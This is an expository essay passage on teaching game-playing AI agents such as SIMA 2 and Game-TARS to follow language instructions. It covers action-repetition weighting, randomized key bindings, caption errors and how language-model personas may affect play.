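A description written after gameplay may fit what happened without matching what the player intended. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) therefore uses two kinds of recordings. In some, people played freely and later described their own actions. In others, one person watched and gave live instructions to another, who controlled the character. The live instruction causes the action, and the person giving it can ask for something the player wouldn't have done otherwise. When that happens, the agent can't predict the behavior from the scene alone, so it has to attend to the words.

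DeepMind had used this two-person arrangement before. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson and colleagues began with an agent trained to imitate people giving and following instructions in a simulated playroom. People then interacted with the agent, and annotators marked moments where it moved toward or away from the requested goal. The researchers used these marks to train a Bradley-Terry reward model that compared two moments from the same episode. Reinforcement learning with this reward model improved the agent on all the researchers' measures, including people's judgments during live interaction.

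The instruction made those judgments much easier to interpret. Someone who sees an agent walk past a bookshelf can't tell whether that was a mistake without knowing what the agent was supposed to do. Because the annotators marked moments, their judgments also showed which part of an episode went wrong, which the single score per run in Bleeding Edge did not.

### When habit overrides the task

An agent may still not follow instructions even when its training data includes them. *Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes this failure in detail. The researchers further trained models that had already been trained on text and images, using more than 20,000 hours of play along with other data. The resulting agents had learned a lot about games in general, but also which keys players usually press.

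This caused two problems. First, an agent might press a key that had the wrong function in the current game. For example, it might press the space bar to jump, as players do in most games, even if the prompt listed the up arrow as the jump key. Second, it might ignore both the screen and the instruction and keep pressing common keys, such as W, which usually moves the character forward. A language model would fail in a comparable way if it continued with a popular phrase whatever the user had asked.

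Part of the cause lies in the recordings. Players hold keys down, so more than 90% of the recorded actions repeated the one before. An agent can get a low loss by copying its own last action, and the rare steps where a player changes course contribute little to training. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of repeated actions:

loss = − Σ w_t log p(a_t | history), with w_t = (1/2)^(k−1)

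Here k counts how many steps in a row the player has taken the same action, including the current one. A new action has a weight of 1, its first repetition ½, the next ¼, and so on. Holding W for 20 steps then counts for about as much as two separate actions. A comparison with the ordinary loss gave these results:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Reduced weight for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded actions | 59% | 47% |
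| Accuracy when not repeating the last action | 12% | 39% |
| Success in exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success in combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in crafting and using menus | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The agent became worse at predicting human players' actions overall but better at playing. How closely a cloned policy matches recordings can be a misleading measure of how well it plays, because most of that match may come from predicting that a held key stays held.

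Agents can also copy their past actions less as models and datasets grow. Yue and colleagues had to hide past actions from the first Pixels2Play because it looked good on recordings but played badly. They put those actions back in the open version, and the agent held keys in a more human way. They also swapped in pictures from other scenes and measured how much the agent's predictions changed. They found that larger models trained on more data generally relied more on the picture. This makes the agent more responsive to the screen, but not necessarily to an instruction.

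#### Making the prompt worth reading

To make the agent follow its prompt, *Game-TARS* trains it further on about 2,000 hours of play, in part by changing the controls at random. In one recording, the researchers might replace every W with an X and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". The picture and the player's behavior stay the same, so the agent can find the right key only by reading the prompt or looking at which keys it has already pressed.

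If the replacement key could be any of 26 letters, an agent that ignores the prompt has to guess the first press, for a loss of ln 26, or about 3.3. An agent that reads the prompt avoids almost all of that loss. With ordinary recordings, the difference between the two agents would be close to zero, because W nearly always means forward. Randomizing the keys creates mutual information between the prompt and the key presses, which the original recordings lacked.

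To teach the agent what each key does, the researchers also had it infer which action led from one picture to the next. They put an explicit task instruction in every prompt. For actions that are hard to describe, such as a special attack, they sometimes replaced the written description with short clips of the key and its effect.

The paper's ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, cover the loss and the agent's reasoning but don't separate the effects of random keys, action inference and explicit instructions. On more than 800 Minecraft tasks, the finished agent averaged 72% success in exploring and handling objects and 66% in combat, compared with 8% and 4% for STEVE-1. But the two agents also differ in size, data and the models they started from. Training on other games alone raised Game-TARS's success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, so better instructions can't explain all of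 its success.

Random keys also solve only part of the problem. They teach the agent to read how to move, but an agent could learn this perfectly and still do whatever task the scene suggests. Teaching it to read the task in the same way would require many recordings that start from the same scene and lead to different goals. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (November 2026) comes close to this by having a program generate games for particular skills. Scripted players supply the demonstrations, and an automatic check removes tasks that an agent could solve without reading the instruction. This approach needs no new human play, but it loses the variety of human players that a mixture of styles would come from.

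### What a language model adds

*SIMA 2* compares two agents that both follow language instructions. The first SIMA learned language only from its gameplay annotations, which limited it to their vocabulary. DeepMind built the second on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it on a mixture of gameplay and the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. In games from its training set, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA.

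SIMA 2 also understood kinds of requests that were not in its gameplay data. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote in its reasoning that this meant the red house and went there. It followed instructions in French and Chinese, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, the first SIMA completed 2 of 50 types of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because SIMA 2 was also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

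Language knowledge alone was of little use for control. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The agent needed both language knowledge and gameplay training, along with examples that connected them. Most of the human data taught it to move, but recorded play contains no inner reasoning or conversation. To teach the agent how its movements relate to what it writes, DeepMind selected a relatively small number of good examples and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to match what was on the screen.

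The combination weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. After its training, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science, in relative terms. These drops are modest for a model that had learned to output keystrokes, but they show that this tuning did more than select an existing behavior.

DeepMind also used a small set of human preferences to tune the scoring of an agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game outside the training set. Gemini scored the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the researchers adjusted its scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, and over several rounds its average score on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50, the threshold for success. As in Bleeding Edge, the preferences shaped the scoring,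 and the agent still had to learn by playing. The difference is that Gemini could already interpret words and images, and its training covered far more than that of the model used for scoring in Bleeding Edge.

### What an instruction leaves open

The instruction "Defeat the guard" specifies a task but not how to carry it out. Players who receive it will still differ in whether they attack at once, wait for an opening or try above all to avoid being hit. In the mixture formula, the instruction fixes the goal and leaves the rest of z, including style and skill, as mixed as before.

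Instructions could describe style, but the captioning process tends to leave it out. Yue and colleagues prompted their captioning model to note new objectives, landmarks, weapon changes and shifts of tactics, at least eight seconds apart unless the strategy changes sooner, and to skip small repeated events. But a cautious player may differ from a reckless one mainly in these, such as how often they stop behind a wall. Some of the example instructions come close to describing a style, like running past an enemy without fighting. The researchers also ruled out directions such as "turn left", so an agent trained on these captions would have little practice with a request to take the right-hand jumppad in Bleeding Edge, and the developer would have to describe something visible near it instead.

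An instruction can't supply skill either. SIMA 2 still had trouble with combat, partly because it requires fast and precise movement. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that agents trained on many games often sacrifice precise control and reliability over long tasks. *Cortex*, a small agent that plays only Quake, got further through the game's first level than NitroGen or the smallest open Pixels2Play, its developer reported in July 2026. Cortex learned from about 475 hours of Quake in the Pixels2Play collection, so its advantage over the Pixels2Play agent came from specializing and from a different design, not from extra recordings of the game. One level is a narrow test, but the result is consistent with NitroGen's small gain on game-specific tasks.

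#### When the description is wrong

Wrong captions do more harm when the behavior is rare. Suppose 90% of players take a blue door and 10% a red one, and the captioner names the wrong door 20% of the time. Of every 100 recordings, 8 show a player taking the red door with the right caption, and 18 show a player taking the blue door with a caption that says "red". An agent that learns these recordings perfectly will take the red door only 31% of the time when told to, but will take the blue door 97% of the time when told to. This is a problem because developers mostly need instructions for behavior that the agent wouldn't choose anyway.

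Game-TARS's developers tried to avoid such errors by having players say what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played, because they considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct these thoughts later. But some players stopped moving to talk, so many recorded thoughts came with no action, and an agent could learn to stand still whenever it reasons. The developers then had the agent propose new thoughts and kept a thought only if it led the agent to predict the action the player took. This removes many irrelevant thoughts, but a false reason that happens to lead to the right action would still pass this test.

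The agent's own text can also mislead it during play. Game-TARS had a 55% success rate in Minecraft with no reasoning, but only 45% when it reasoned at every step, partly because it would write that it had reached a goal when it hadn't, and then stop. An agent that reasoned only at selected moments reached 63%. But in the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step more than doubled the score.

### A character that comes with the language model

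An agent built on a language model also inherits that model's personas. If it writes out its reasoning, it can describe itself as a particular kind of player, and what it writes becomes part of the input for its next action. NitroGen may have learned to play like different kinds of player, but it has no way to describe itself as one of them.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro using extra software tools to play Pokémon, a game in which the player leads a team of creatures through caves and battles. When the team was close to defeat, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, which the report compares to panic. Its play also seemed to get worse. For stretches it stopped using a tool that finds a path through the map, although the tool was still available. This happened often enough for viewers of the livestream to notice.

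On the persona account, the model continued the alarmed sentences as an alarmed writer would, and alarmed people overlook things. But the same behavior could arise without the model taking on a character. Low health is an urgent problem worth mentioning, and the repeated sentences may have drawn the model's attention away from the description of the tool. The evidence comes from a few long games, and nobody removed the alarmed sentences to see whether the play recovered.

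Either way, the case shows that a trait expressed in text can accompany a change in how a model plays. That could make agents like SIMA 2 easier to steer than a purely cloned policy, because a developer could try to select a calm or careful character with a few written examples and rely on the agent's reasoning to apply it in the game. Pokémon suits this approach because the game waits for each decision and the model chooses its moves through text. In a real-time fight, most actions follow from the screen with little or no reasoning, so an agent might write careful plans but keep attacking as it learned to do from thousands of players.

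DeepMind's tests score whether SIMA 2 completes a task, so they wouldn't reveal a persona that changes what the agent says but not how it plays. A direct test would give it the same task twice, describing the agent once as cautious and once as reckless, and measure how close it goes to enemies and how soon it retreats. If its conversation changed but these measurements didn't, the persona would have affected only its language.
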